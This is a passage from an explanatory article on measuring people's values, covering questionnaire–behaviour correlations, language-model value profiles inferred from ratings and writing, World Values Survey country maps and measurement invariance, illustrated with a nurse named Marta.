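where each *w* is the weight of a value, and *a* and *b* are how well the two options serve it. One choice gives the researcher one inequality, and countless sets of weights satisfy it. Multiplying every weight by the same number never changes a choice, so choices, like centred scores, show only relative importance.

For example, a hospital asks its staff for €50 each towards a children's ward. A sponsor will top up every gift to €150, and the hospital will put the donors' names on a wall. Giving serves both a donor's care for the children and her status. If we measure the weights she puts on care and status in units of what €50 is worth to her, she gives publicly when their sum exceeds 1, but anonymously only when the weight on care alone exceeds 1.

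| Donor | Care | Status | Gives publicly | Gives anonymously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1.2 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Finn | 1.2 | 1.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Eva | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Dev | 0 | 1.2 | Yes | No |

All four give publicly, so the public gift doesn't show who cares about the children. The anonymous offer shows that Carla and Finn care enough to give without credit. It doesn't show that Finn also wants status, and it doesn't distinguish Eva, who cares, from Dev, who doesn't.

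Varying the price would distinguish all four donors. The sponsor keeps the total at €150, while the researcher finds the most each donor would pay anonymously and publicly. Eva would pay up to €30 anonymously and €60 publicly, so care is worth €30 to her and status another €30. Dev would pay nothing anonymously and up to €60 publicly. Carla would pay up to €60 either way, and Finn would pay up to €60 anonymously and €120 publicly.

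Even this depends on anonymity removing only the status a donor gains from giving, but it also removes the pressure of colleagues looking on. A donor might want publicity because it encourages others to give, in which case the public gift does express care.

Different people can also do the same thing for opposite reasons. Skimina and colleagues describe earlier work on "value-ambivalent" acts, which serve values on one side of the circle for some people and on the other side for others. Across a whole sample, these opposite links can cancel out. This could be why the frequency of giving to charity correlated at −.01 with both kinds of benevolence among 703 Poles they surveyed, though the data can't confirm it. Giving correlated at .13 with tradition and with societal security, so church collections may account for some of the giving.

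Helping can also be associated with a wish for power. Among the British students, having helped a stranger push a car correlated at .25 with valuing dominance over people. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* suggests that people may help others to gain status. People who like being in charge may also be quicker to step in.

An act can also have causes other than values. Giving €50 is a bigger sacrifice for a cleaner than for a surgeon, so the surgeon may look more generous even if both care equally. In the app study, participants said that other people or circumstances had imposed 31% of their activities. Skimina and colleagues left these out of their analysis, but a researcher who sees only the act can't tell whether it was imposed. Habit is another cause. A monthly donation that Marta set up ten years ago reflects her priorities at the time, and she may have forgotten about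 it.

Mistakes and passing moods make choices partly random. Researchers often allow for this with a logistic model, in which

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/n))

Here *d* is A's advantage in the weighted sum and *n* is the amount of randomness. The person picks A 73% of the time when *d* and *n* are both 1, and also when they are both 2. Someone with strong priorities who chooses carelessly can therefore look the same as someone with weak priorities who chooses carefully, however often the researcher repeats the question.

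### How well questionnaire scores predict behaviour

If values affect behaviour, people's scores on a values questionnaire should be related to what they do. Bardi and Schwartz tested this for all ten values in *Values and Behavior* (2003), using common behaviours they had chosen in advance to express each one.

| Relation to behaviour | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
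| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that norms explain the difference. If everyone on Marta's ward covers for sick colleagues because the ward expects it, those who value benevolence will do so barely more often than the rest. Care could still be a real motive for some of them, even if the correlation is weak. Still, benevolence, the top value in Marta's profile, is among the values whose scores correlate most weakly with everyday behaviour.

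This was a favourable test because they chose behaviours that were meant to express values. Skimina and colleagues ran a harder test with the 703 Poles, using an existing list of 209 everyday acts that nobody had selected to express values. Participants reported how often they had done each act in the past year, and filled in the PVQ-RR about two weeks later. Most correlations between values and acts were weak. Among the highest were .37 between tradition and following religious programmes, .32 between freedom of thought and buying books, and .26 between hedonism and getting drunk.

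Skimina and colleagues found a clear pattern for only four of the nineteen values: freedom of thought, stimulation, tradition and concern for nature. The list contained few acts involving work or interaction with other people, so it was unlikely to capture achievement or benevolence.

Van den Berg and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, significant correlations between general moral values and specific moral acts were no higher than .2 to .3. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures share 4 to 9% of their variance. If both measures follow a normal distribution, about 56 to 60% of the people in the top half for the value will also be in the top half for the behaviour, compared with 50% by chance.

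The link between values and votes falls in the same range. *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries* (Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen, 2024) compared the answers of 20,464 people with expert ratings of the parties they had voted for. Values, above all universalism, shared 8% of their variance with a party's position on cultural issues such as civil liberties and national tradition, 4% with its economic position and 1% with how populist it was.

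Some of the link between people's values and their votes may exist because voting for a party changes their values. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen give the example of someone who votes for a party because its leader has a nice voice, notices that it campaigns for the environment, and comes to care more about nature.

*An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reports higher figures, from 236 psychology students, 212 of them women.

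| Instrument | Helping | Mental health | Environmental behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-RR (19 values) | 14% | 16% | 23% |
| Basic Value Survey (6 types of value) | 6% | 3% | 8% |
| Social value orientation | Under 1% | Under 1% | 2% |

The percentages are shares of variance explained, adjusted for the number of scores in each instrument. They aren't directly comparable with the 4 to 9% above, because each PVQ-RR figure combines nineteen scores, the students reported their values and behaviour in the same survey, and mental health isn't a behaviour. The comparison favours the PVQ-RR over the other two instruments, but it started with seven instruments and dropped four, mainly because their scores were unreliable in this sample.

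Van den Berg and colleagues found much weaker relations in three Dutch studies. The first, with 2,320 people, used six items about care and fairness from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The scores did not significantly predict who volunteered or who spent more hours looking after someone informally.

In the second study, 1,396 people answered items from the Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire and reported how well they had followed the COVID-19 rules in spring 2020. Together, group loyalty, reciprocity, deference and fairness explained between 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points more of the variance in reported compliance than age, gender and education alone. The strongest link was between fairness and social distancing, with a standardised coefficient of .15.

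The moral scales in this study were unreliable, with alphas from .49 to .61. Van den Berg and colleagues got similar results when they entered the items separately, but that doesn't remove the error in each item. Correcting for unreliability in both the fairness and the distancing scores would raise their correlation from .15 to roughly .24, or 6% of the variance. Better scales would help, but probably not enough to make the relation strong.

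The third study compared general with specific values among 2,379 people. The general care and fairness score predicted eating meat substitutes with a coefficient of .07, compared with .23 for a score measuring care and fairness towards animals. Once the animal score was in the model, the general score no longer predicted eating meat substitutes. Even the animal score had a coefficient of only −.07 for the number of days on which people ate chicken. Chicken was a poor choice of outcome, since someone may eat less of it and more beef.

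Van den Berg and colleagues attribute the weak results to the steps between a value and an act. People have to notice that the value is at stake, judge what it requires, decide to act on that judgment and manage to do so. A competing value, pressure from others or lack of time can interfere at each step. Marta may value fairness but never notice that she gives talkative patients more attention. On this account, a specific score does better because it already reflects whether people see the issue as a moral one and how they weigh it.

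The specific score also measures something closer to an attitude than to a value that applies across many situations. It includes items such as "I feel a strong emotional bond with animals" and opinions about society's duties to them. A profile made of such scores would predict more, but it would be much longer because each topic would need a new scale.

### Single acts and patterns of acts

Weak relations with single acts are what we should expect if values are long-term priorities. What Marta does tonight depends on how tired she is and who is asking, and such influences partly cancel out over many acts. If every act correlates at *r* with a value, and the acts correlate at *c* with each other, then the total of *k* acts correlates with the value at

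r√k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1)c)

With *r* = .15 and *c* = .10, ten acts give a correlation of .34, and no number of acts can raise it above .47. If the acts have more in common (*c* = .30), ten give only .25, because whatever else they share doesn't cancel out.

Skimina and colleagues offer some support for this. When they combined the ten acts most closely related to each value, the totals correlated with the values at .32 on average. However, they picked those ten from 209 acts and tested them on the same people. If the acts were unrelated to the value and to each other, this procedure would still produce a correlation of about .28 in a sample of 703. The average of .32 is therefore weak evidence, even though that chance figure is lower when acts are related to each other, as many of these are. The correlations for tradition and freedom of thought, both .45, are more convincing.

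The British students' scales avoid this problem because other researchers had compiled them earlier. Valuing nature correlated .48 with the scale of twelve environmental acts, such as turning off unused lights. Part of this correlation may come from wording, since a portrait of someone who cares for nature is close in meaning to the acts themselves. Valuing nature also correlated .29 with the scale of twenty helping acts, more than any other value did. The two kinds of benevolence correlated only .17 and .20 with helping.

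The Dutch results don't refute the claim that values predict broad patterns, because Van den Berg and colleagues didn't combine different kinds of acts. Their questions covered long periods, such as four weeks of meals or a year of informal care, but each question concerned one kind of act. Repetition averages out bad days and forgetfulness, but not lasting circumstances, such as a sick parent or a family that likes chicken.

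A vote is a single act, yet the 8% of variance it shares with values corresponds to a correlation of about .28, not far below the average for the ten-act totals. Parties openly offer different priorities, voting takes little effort, and the ballot is secret. How clearly an act makes people choose between values may therefore matter as much as how many acts a researcher adds up.

A fairer test of patterns would choose the acts in one sample and check them in another, preferably with partner ratings or records instead of self-reports. Until someone does this for benevolence, an ordinary list of Marta's good deeds gives little basis for inferring how much she cares about others. Correlation is symmetric, so if a value explains 9% of the variance in an act, the act explains only 9% of the variance in the value. Seeing Marta give up something for others in several parts of her life, when nobody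 was watching or expecting it, would be better evidence.

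## Value profiles inferred from a person's ratings and writing

Language models can build a value profile from the comments a person has marked as offensive, their answers to opinion polls or their blog posts. Many people have left such records without ever filling in a values questionnaire. They have nothing extra to do and may not know that the profile exists, which raises questions of consent. As with inferences from behaviour, several different values could explain the same record.

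### From ratings to a text and back

Suppose Marta has marked ten online comments as toxic or not. A researcher gives six of these ratings to a language model and asks which values might explain them. The model writes: "Dislikes insults aimed at individuals. Tolerates swearing. Protective of sick and vulnerable people." A second model receives this text, but not the six ratings, and predicts how Marta marked the other four comments. If the text improves the predictions, it contains some information about her.

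Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They call the first model the encoder and the second the decoder. The encoder is an ordinary language model prompted to list values or beliefs the rater may have, general enough to apply to other situations. They tell it that it is "okay to be speculative as long as you are exhaustive". They trained only the decoder, partly to keep the profiles readable. Training both models together might have led the encoder to write profiles that predicted ratings but whose words no longer had their usual meaning.

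They trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. They also split each rater's ratings at random, using one part to write the profile and the other to check the predictions. They repeated the procedure with five random splits of the raters.

| Dataset | Task | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Answer US opinion survey questions | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Mark online comments as toxic or not | 864 | 37,000 |
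| DICES | Judge whether conversations are toxic | 160 | 65,000 |
| ValuePrism | Judge whether actions are moral | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| Habermas | Rate agreement with opinions on UK issues | 259 | 3,100 |
| PRISM | Choose the better of two chatbot replies | 1,400 | 8,000 |

The last two datasets are small and gave noisy results, so Sorensen and colleagues concentrate on the first four. One of these, ValuePrism, has no human raters, and its judgments are machine-generated (Sorensen, 2025, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*). The researchers treated each value, right or duty in it as a rater, so a profile only has to recover the value that produced the judgments. The evidence about people therefore comes mainly from the other three datasets.

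### Usable information

The decoder gives a probability to each possible answer. Its loss on a rating is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the person actually chose. If it gives "toxic" 80% and Marta did mark the comment as toxic, the loss is 0.22. If she didn't, the loss is 1.61. The usable information in a profile is the amount by which the average loss falls when the decoder receives it:

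usable information = loss without the profile − loss with the profile

Sorensen and colleagues train a separate decoder for each kind of information, and one that receives no information about the rater. In an invented example, the loss is 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with the person's raw ratings and 0.86 with the profile. The raw ratings reduce the loss by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.14, so the profile preserves 0.14 ÷ 0.20 = 70% of the usable information in the ratings. At these losses, a decoder typically gives the right answer a probability of 37% with no information, 42% with the profile and 45% with the raw ratings.

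The real losses, with profiles by the strongest encoder, Gemini 1.5 Pro, were as follows.

| Dataset | No information | Demographics | Profile | Raw ratings | Preserved by profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | .987 | .859 | .870 | .829 | 74% |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | .569 | .565 | .509 | .489 | 76% |
| DICES | .668 | .667 | .594 | .563 | 71% |
| ValuePrism | .852 | – | .566 | .547 | 94% |

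The profile preserved over 70% on all four datasets, but the total was modest. In the three datasets with human raters, the profile lowered the loss by only 10 to 12%. Accuracy rose from 52% to 60% on OpinionQA and by about four percentage points on each of the other two.

Eight raw ratings predicted a person's other ratings at least as well as the profile did. On OpinionQA, eight of a person's answers and the profile both gave a loss of .870. On the two toxicity datasets, the profile did better than four raw ratings but worse than eight. Someone who only wants to predict Marta's next rating could therefore give the decoder eight of her earlier ones instead of the profile. The profile's advantage is that Marta can read it and object to it.

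The 70% may also be too high. According to the paper, the encoder received all the ratings set aside for writing the profile, but the decoder received at most 32 raw ratings, or 16 in DICES. DICES raters gave about 400 ratings each, so the encoder often had far more ratings than the decoder. A decoder that could use all of them might predict better, which would lower the 70%.

The result also depends on the encoder. Profiles written by a smaller encoder, with 27 billion parameters, preserved 76% of the raw ratings' reduction in loss on OpinionQA but only 33% on Hatespeech-Kumar. On DICES, they made predictions worse than having no profile. The percentage means little when the raw ratings barely help. On PRISM, the raw ratings lowered the loss by .009 and the profile lowered it by .020, which gives a figure of 220%.

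Demographics barely helped predict the toxicity ratings. Eighteen facts about each Hatespeech-Kumar rater, including age, education and political affiliation, lowered the loss by .003, compared with .060 for the profile. OpinionQA was the exception, because political views predict answers to political questions. Ideology alone lowered the loss there by .091, while race, sex and income each lowered it by no more than .004. Ideology is arguably not a demographic fact, since people report it by stating their opinions. Without political and religious questions, demographics would have predicted OpinionQA answers poorly too.

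### Grouping people by profile

Sorensen and colleagues also used the profiles to sort raters into groups. They picked 100 profiles at random and had the decoder predict the answers to every item under each one. They then searched for the two, four or eight profiles that gave the lowest total loss when each rater received the one that best fitted their ratings. A new rater joins the group whose profile best predicts their existing ratings. This method can group two raters who have rated none of the same items, whereas older methods compare people's answers to the same items.

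| Dataset | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups | Individual profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 56% | 69% | 77% | 74% |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | −5% | 37% | 46% | 76% |
| DICES | 60% | 88% | 93% | 71% |
| ValuePrism | 0% | 20% | 23% | 94% |

The percentages are shares of the usable information in the raw ratings. The profile groups gave better predictions than the best demographic grouping of similar size. On OpinionQA, for example, four profile groups gave a loss of .878, compared with .896 for grouping people by ideology.

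On OpinionQA and DICES, choosing one of eight stock profiles for each person worked at least as well as writing an individual profile. Either people in these datasets fall into a few types, or the encoder missed what was particular to each person and added speculation that made the profiles worse. On Hatespeech-Kumar, individual profiles did much better than stock profiles, so there they must capture something more personal.

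Sorensen lists the group profiles given to the decoder. One OpinionQA profile includes nationalism, law and order and support for the military, while another includes progressive politics and diplomacy. One of the groups consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals. When DICES is split into two groups, one profile describes a "high tolerance for offensive language and behavior" and the other a strong reaction to hate speech. Those differences cut across age, gender, race and education.

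### Values in a person's own writing

Unlike a rating, a blog has no fixed set of answers. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) developed a three-step method for measuring values in free text, Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics with Large Language Models*. They also apply it to the output of language models.

First, a language model breaks the text into short statements that express a value and make sense on their own, such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities". A second model, which Ye and colleagues trained for the purpose, estimates whether each statement is relevant to a given value and whether it supports or opposes that value. The statement's score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition. Irrelevant and neutral statements get no score. Finally, the researcher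 averages the scores for each value across all of the person's statements.

If Marta's blog contains three statements relevant to benevolence, with scores of +0.9, +0.7 and −0.4, her benevolence score is their average, +0.4. This measures how favourably she writes about benevolence, not how important it is to her. A blogger who praises tradition once might score +0.9, while another who writes about it every week, with some doubts, averages +0.5. The average doesn't reflect how often each blogger writes about tradition.

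Both models did well on their own tasks. Trained annotators agreed in over 85% of cases that the extracted statements met Ye and colleagues' criteria. The scoring model correctly judged relevance for 90.0% of 200 questionnaire items and direction for 91.5%. However, questionnaire items are tidier than sentences from a blog, and scoring a sentence correctly is easier than describing its author's values.

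Ye and colleagues tested the whole method on 791 blogs. In 86.6% of 48,888 statement-value pairs, the statement's score was consistent with the blogger's average score for that value. They take this as a sign of stability, but each statement is included in the average it is compared with. If nearly all bloggers write approvingly about benevolence, most statements will also match their blogger's average even if the bloggers don't differ from one another. A more informative test would score two halves of each blog separately and check whether the bloggers who rank high on a value in one half also rank high on it in the other.

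Related values mostly lay close together on a map of the scores, as in Schwartz's circle, but conservation was further from the other three broad groups than the theory predicts. This is weak support for the scores, because language models can reproduce much of the circle from the meanings of words, as Pellert and colleagues found with the PVQ.

GPV scores showed almost no agreement with scores from the Personal Values Dictionary, which estimates values by counting words associated with them. The correlations were .04 for self-transcendence, .07 for conservation, .04 for openness to change and .09 for self-enhancement. With 791 people, a correlation has to reach about .07 to be distinguishable from zero, and only the one for self-enhancement clearly does. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations are not strong but count them in the method's favour because they mostly have the expected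 sign.

The dictionary may be worse than GPV. Ye and colleagues show a blog post in which the dictionary counts the word "money" towards power, although the blogger had only picked some up. It also misses a pupil's delight at a teacher's praise, which GPV scores as achievement. But one example can't show that GPV scores most authors correctly. Checking its scores against bloggers' own answers to a questionnaire would require recruiting bloggers willing to fill one in.

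Ye and colleagues also report that men scored higher on values such as power and women on values such as benevolence, consistent with earlier research. They call this predictive validity, but it concerns averages for large groups. Men and women may also blog about different subjects, which would affect the scores even if their values were the same.

Any method based on writing has to handle values that the writer never mentions. For example, someone may never mention security in messages to friends because they already have it. *Value Faces* (2026), which scores people's values separately for each of their relationships, instructs the scoring model to distinguish "no data" from evidence that the writer rejects a value.

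### Personas from survey answers

A profile can also be a list of sentences, each based on one survey answer. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) uses ten items from the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries. A language model turns each possible answer into a sentence beginning with "You", and the ten sentences that match a respondent's answers form a persona. Another model then answers 35 other survey questions as that persona. The average of its answers over many personas from one country is the prediction for that country.

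The study tested 12 models on ten countries. The error is the average gap between the predicted and actual national mean, as a share of the answer scale.

| Instruction to the model | Ten countries | United Kingdom | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as a typical human | .164 | .124 | .210 |
| Answer as a typical person from the country | .154 | .117 | .174 |
| Answer as a demographic persona | .138 | .100 | .175 |
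| Answer as a value persona | .108 | .086 | .121 |

An error of .108 is about one point on a ten-point scale. Value personas helped most in countries such as Ghana, where the models did worst without them. Part of the gain probably comes from overlap in subject matter between the ten items and the questions to be predicted. For instance, the items include one about homosexuality, and the questions include one about divorce. People who answer one permissively tend to answer the other permissively too, whatever their underlying values.

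Sentences also worked much better than raw survey answers in Abels and colleagues' experiments, whereas raw ratings beat profiles in Sorensen and colleagues' experiments. This may be because Sorensen and colleagues trained a decoder to use raw ratings, while Abels and colleagues only gave the raw answers to existing models in a prompt. It may also matter that Abels and colleagues' personas keep a sentence for every answer, while an encoder's summary can leave information out.

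The wording of the sentences also mattered. Abels and colleagues asked for sentences that rule out conclusions the answer doesn't support. For example, someone who opposes homosexuality need not be conservative about everything else. The errors grew when they left out this instruction, so without such wording a model can infer a whole ideology from a single opinion.

Abels and colleagues state that better predictions of national averages do not imply accurate prediction of individual responses. The personas' answers also varied much less than those of real people. Abels and colleagues corrected this by adjusting the probability *p* of each answer, numbered *r*, to

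q ∝ p^(1/T) · e^(βr)

A larger *T* spreads the answers out, and β keeps their average the same. The corrected spread is close to the spread of human answers, but the correction adds no information about individual respondents.

### Whether the text describes values

A system can predict a person's judgments without representing any values. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) describes a model that represents each person by a few numbers instead of a text. From 10 to 20 judgments, it predicted that person's judgments of things they had never seen, including faces, artworks and jokes. Since taste in faces isn't a value, good predictions show that people differ consistently, but not that they differ in their values. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about inferred profiles in general, and recommends checking whether they improve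 on simple descriptions or a few earlier answers.

Some of Sorensen and colleagues' profiles explicitly describe rating habits. The DICES profiles include "inconsistency in application of criteria" and a focus on the last turn of the conversation. Even the lines that sound like values may describe habits. A bored rater who clicks "not toxic" on nearly everything would look like someone with a high tolerance for offensive language. Researchers could test for this by giving a decoder only how often each rater chose "toxic". If it predicts the ratings as well as a decoder given the profile, values aren't needed to explain them.

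Ideology accounts for much of the OpinionQA result. With demographics, including ideology and party, the decoder's loss was .859, and adding the profile lowered it to .829. That is a reduction of .030, compared with .117 for the profile on its own, so roughly three quarters of the profile's usable information overlapped with facts such as party and ideology. The rest might reflect values or narrower opinions, since many lines in the profiles concern single issues such as voter fraud and are therefore attitudes by the definitions used for Marta.

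A few further tests would separate these explanations.

| Test | If the text describes values | If it records a rating habit | If it records ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which comments are acceptable instead of which are toxic | Judgments stay the same | A habit of picking one option reverses them | Judgments stay the same |
| Predict choices in a different kind of task | Predictions improve | Little or no improvement | Improvement mainly on political matters |
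| Compare people with the same ideology | The text still predicts differences | It predicts differences only in the same rating task | It no longer helps |

The second test matters most, because a value should apply across situations. Sorensen and colleagues split each person's ratings at random, so the profile and the predictions concerned the same kind of task. A researcher could instead write Marta's profile from her toxicity ratings and use it to predict how she divides money between charities.

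Two of their additional experiments come closer to this. In one, they used profiles to predict the written reasons that people in the Habermas dataset gave for their ratings. The profiles didn't help significantly. Earlier examples of a person's writing did, though perhaps only because they revealed the person's style. The dataset was also their smallest, so a larger study might find an effect. In the other experiment, they tried decoders that hadn't been trained on the dataset being tested. An off-the-shelf chat model with a profile answered 50% of OpinionQA questions correctly, compared with 60% for the trained decoder. The chat model also hadn't learned which answers were typical, so the profile doesn't account for the whole difference. But a profile that needs a specially trained decoder is less useful to an ordinary assistant.

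Researchers can also design tasks to separate values from the surface features that usually accompany them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) uses options that each combine a value with a surface feature. Suppose Marta always prefers the kinder of two replies, and the kinder reply is always the more informal one. Her profile could mention kindness when what she likes is informality. Offering her a kind, formal reply and an unkind, informal one would show whether she is choosing for kindness or informality.

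Researchers can also check a profile by asking the person it describes. Sorensen and colleagues leave human evaluation of their profiles to future work, but Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people correct a model's inferences as it made them. In one experiment, 450 people made 20 choices in moral dilemmas. After each choice, two of the three groups saw three inferences about their preferences on matters such as privacy or tradition. One group could keep or remove each inference, and the other could change its strength. The corrections raised accuracy over predictions from the choices alone by 4.5 percentage points in the first group and 2.3 in the second, so people evidently knew something about their reasons that their choices didn't reveal.

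In a parallel experiment with 449 people choosing films, letting people remove wrong inferences did not improve predictions (−0.7 points), yet they clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes. They may have liked it because they had helped to make it. A person's approval is therefore poor evidence that a profile is accurate, and it is safer to test whether their corrections improve predictions of choices they haven't made yet.

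Researchers could also compare inferred profiles with questionnaires. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) takes its profiles from 959 Americans who completed the 57-item PVQ. If people like these also rated comments or survey questions, an encoder could generate a second profile of each person from the ratings alone. Agreement between the two profiles would be evidence of convergent validity if it were greater than the priorities most people share would explain. Comparing profiles generated from separate halves of a person's ratings would show how much of the text depends on which ratings the encoder received.

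The last check is to edit a single value. Sorensen and colleagues did something similar with whole profiles. They took pairs of profiles that led the decoder to very different predictions, and asked Gemini to match each profile to its prediction. In one case, the decoder was given a profile that stressed individual liberty and predicted a 92% probability that the person would judge it moral to refuse a vaccine. Gemini matched between 80% and 96% of the pairs correctly, depending on the dataset, so the decoder responds sensibly to a profile's text, but it would do so even if the profile were wrong about the person.

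Editing one line at a time could test the profile. If "protective of sick and vulnerable people" is true of Marta, deleting it should worsen predictions of her ratings for comments that mock patients, but not for comments about football. If predictions worsen equally for both, the line was probably indicating that she is strict in general. If they don't change, the line didn't help predict her ratings, even if it seems to fit a nurse.

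## Profiles of groups and comparisons between countries

A hospital that wants to know what matters to its nurses can profile each of them and combine the results, most simply by taking an average. But averaging can hide disagreement. If half the nurses score +1 on self-direction and the other half score −1, the average is 0, and a rota based on it that gives everyone a moderate say over shifts may annoy both halves.

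Adding the spread doesn't fully solve this. The two camps together have a standard deviation of 1, but so could a group whose scores follow a bell curve around 0. In the bell-shaped group, 38% of the nurses are within half a point of the average, compared with none in the divided group. To tell the two groups apart, the hospital needs to know how many nurses have each score.

When the distribution has separate peaks, a researcher can describe the group as a set of clusters, much as Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters by their text profiles. But clustering programs will also split a bell curve in two if told to find two clusters, so the clusters mean little if many people fall between them.

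A profile can also describe the society itself, as when Schwartz infers a culture's values from its institutions and practices. *Changing Mass Priorities* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2010) treats certain widespread attitudes as attributes of a society and finds them as stable as standard social indicators. Since old citizens die and young ones grow up, a stable average suggests that something in the society, such as its schools or laws, keeps reproducing it. However, a quirk in a questionnaire's translation would be just as stable, so stability alone doesn't show that the average reflects an attribute of the society.

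### Relations between countries and between people

Even a correct average doesn't show how a value relates to people's behavior. The table shows nine invented people from three countries. The first number is how much a person values tradition, and the second is how many hours a month they volunteer.

| Country | First resident | Second resident | Third resident | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 7 hours | 2, 8 hours | 3, 9 hours | 2, 8 hours |
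| B | 3, 5 hours | 4, 6 hours | 5, 7 hours | 4, 6 hours |
| C | 5, 3 hours | 6, 4 hours | 7, 5 hours | 6, 4 hours |

In an example with nine people from three countries, people who care more about tradition volunteer more than others in their own country, perhaps through a church. But the more traditional countries have less volunteering on average, perhaps because they are poorer and their residents work longer hours. The correlation is +1 within every country and −1 across the three country averages. Pooling all nine people and ignoring their countries gives a correlation of −.60.

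The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from a relation between groups. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and draw conclusions about groups from a relation between individuals. For example, someone who knew only that people with more traditional values volunteer more in country A might expect a campaign for traditional values to make volunteering much more common across a country.

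### The World Values Survey and its two axes

The best-known profiles of countries come from the World Values Survey, which has polled people since 1981. Its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places each society on two axes that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how important religious doctrine is. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how far people plan their lives independently of their families. A recent version of the map covers 111 societies, according to idw, a German science news service. Researchers have since placed AI models on the same map.

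Each axis uses five indicators. *Inglehart's values*, a list from the Swedish research institute IFFS, gives those for the first axis: the importance of God in the respondent's life, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, whether more respect for authority would be good, and which qualities children should learn. The second axis uses post-materialism, happiness, trust in other people, willingness to sign a petition, and acceptance of homosexuality.

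In the classic procedure, researchers average each of the ten indicators over a country's respondents, then rescale the averages so that 0 is the mean of all countries and 1 is one standard deviation above it. They use factor analysis to find the two weighted sums that best capture how the ten averages vary together. These two sums give a country's position on the map. According to a description of the map hosted by KTH, a Swedish technical university, the two dimensions account for more than 70% of the variance between countries in the ten indicators.

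Here is the first axis for two invented countries, with equal weights for simplicity. Negative numbers are more traditional.

| Indicator | Country P | Country Q |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Abortion | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| National pride | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| Respect for authority | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Qualities for children | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Position | −0.6 | −0.6 |

P and Q are equally traditional on the map, but P is religious, whereas Q is patriotic and respectful of authority. Their positions alone don't show this difference.

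The map also does not show differences within countries. *Researchers develop a method for creating maps* (2026), from the University of the Philippines, describes a technique that draws two kinds of map for each wave of the survey. One shows every country as a point, and the other shows a single country's respondents around their mean. The second kind would show whether a country in the middle of the map has mostly moderate respondents or two distinct groups.

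### Equal values, unequal answers

All of this assumes that an answer means the same thing in every country. Researchers often describe an answer to one question, or item, with the equation

x = t + l·v + e

Here *x* is the answer and *v* is how strongly the person holds the value, which nobody can observe. The loading *l* is how much the answer rises when *v* rises by one. The baseline *t* is the expected answer when *v* is 0. The error *e* covers everything else that affects this answer, such as a slip or a passing mood.

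Take two countries whose residents care equally about tradition, so that *v* is 1 in both, and an item with a loading of 0.5 in both. The baseline is 3.0 in the first country and 3.4 in the second, perhaps because the translation uses a milder word or because people there find it polite to agree. Leaving out error, the average answers are:

first country: 3.0 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5

second country: 3.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.9

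The difference of 0.4 comes from the baselines and doesn't reflect a difference in values. A researcher who assumed a baseline of 3.0 everywhere would put the second country's *v* at (3.9 − 3.0) ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 instead of 1. A bigger sample wouldn't correct this, because averaging over more people reduces random error but leaves the difference in baselines unchanged. Centring would remove the difference only if the baselines of all the other items were higher by the same amount.

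When loadings are unequal, the false gap between groups grows with the strength of the value. If both groups have a baseline of 3.0 but their loadings are 0.5 and 1.0, two people with a *v* of 0, one from each group, both answer 3. With a *v* of 2, they answer 4 and 5.

Measurement invariance rules out such differences. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* introduces the methods to political scientists and distinguishes three levels of it.

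| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which value | Only the general structure of the values |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly a value is related to other things, such as attitudes to immigration |
| Scalar | Also the baselines | Average scores |

To test for these levels, researchers fit one model to all groups at once. They first let loadings and baselines vary between groups, then make the loadings equal, and then the baselines too. Each restriction usually worsens the fit, and a large drop is evidence that the loadings or baselines made equal at that step differ between groups. Researchers often measure fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), on which 1 is perfect. A popular rule is to accept a restriction if the CFI falls by no more than .01.

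Full equality is hard to achieve across dozens of countries, so researchers have developed weaker standards. Partial invariance requires only some of a value's items, usually at least two, to have equal loadings and baselines. Approximate invariance allows all the loadings and baselines to differ slightly. If researchers set the variance of these differences at 0.01, they expect 95% of them to be no larger than about 0.2.

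The tests also can't detect a bias that affects every item for a value equally. Suppose the baselines of all three tradition items are 0.4 higher in one country, and each loading is 0.5. The answers are then the same as if *v* were 0.8 higher, so the model estimates a higher *v* and the items pass. Passing the scalar test makes a comparison of averages more credible, but it can't rule out this kind of bias.

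### Results for Schwartz's questionnaires

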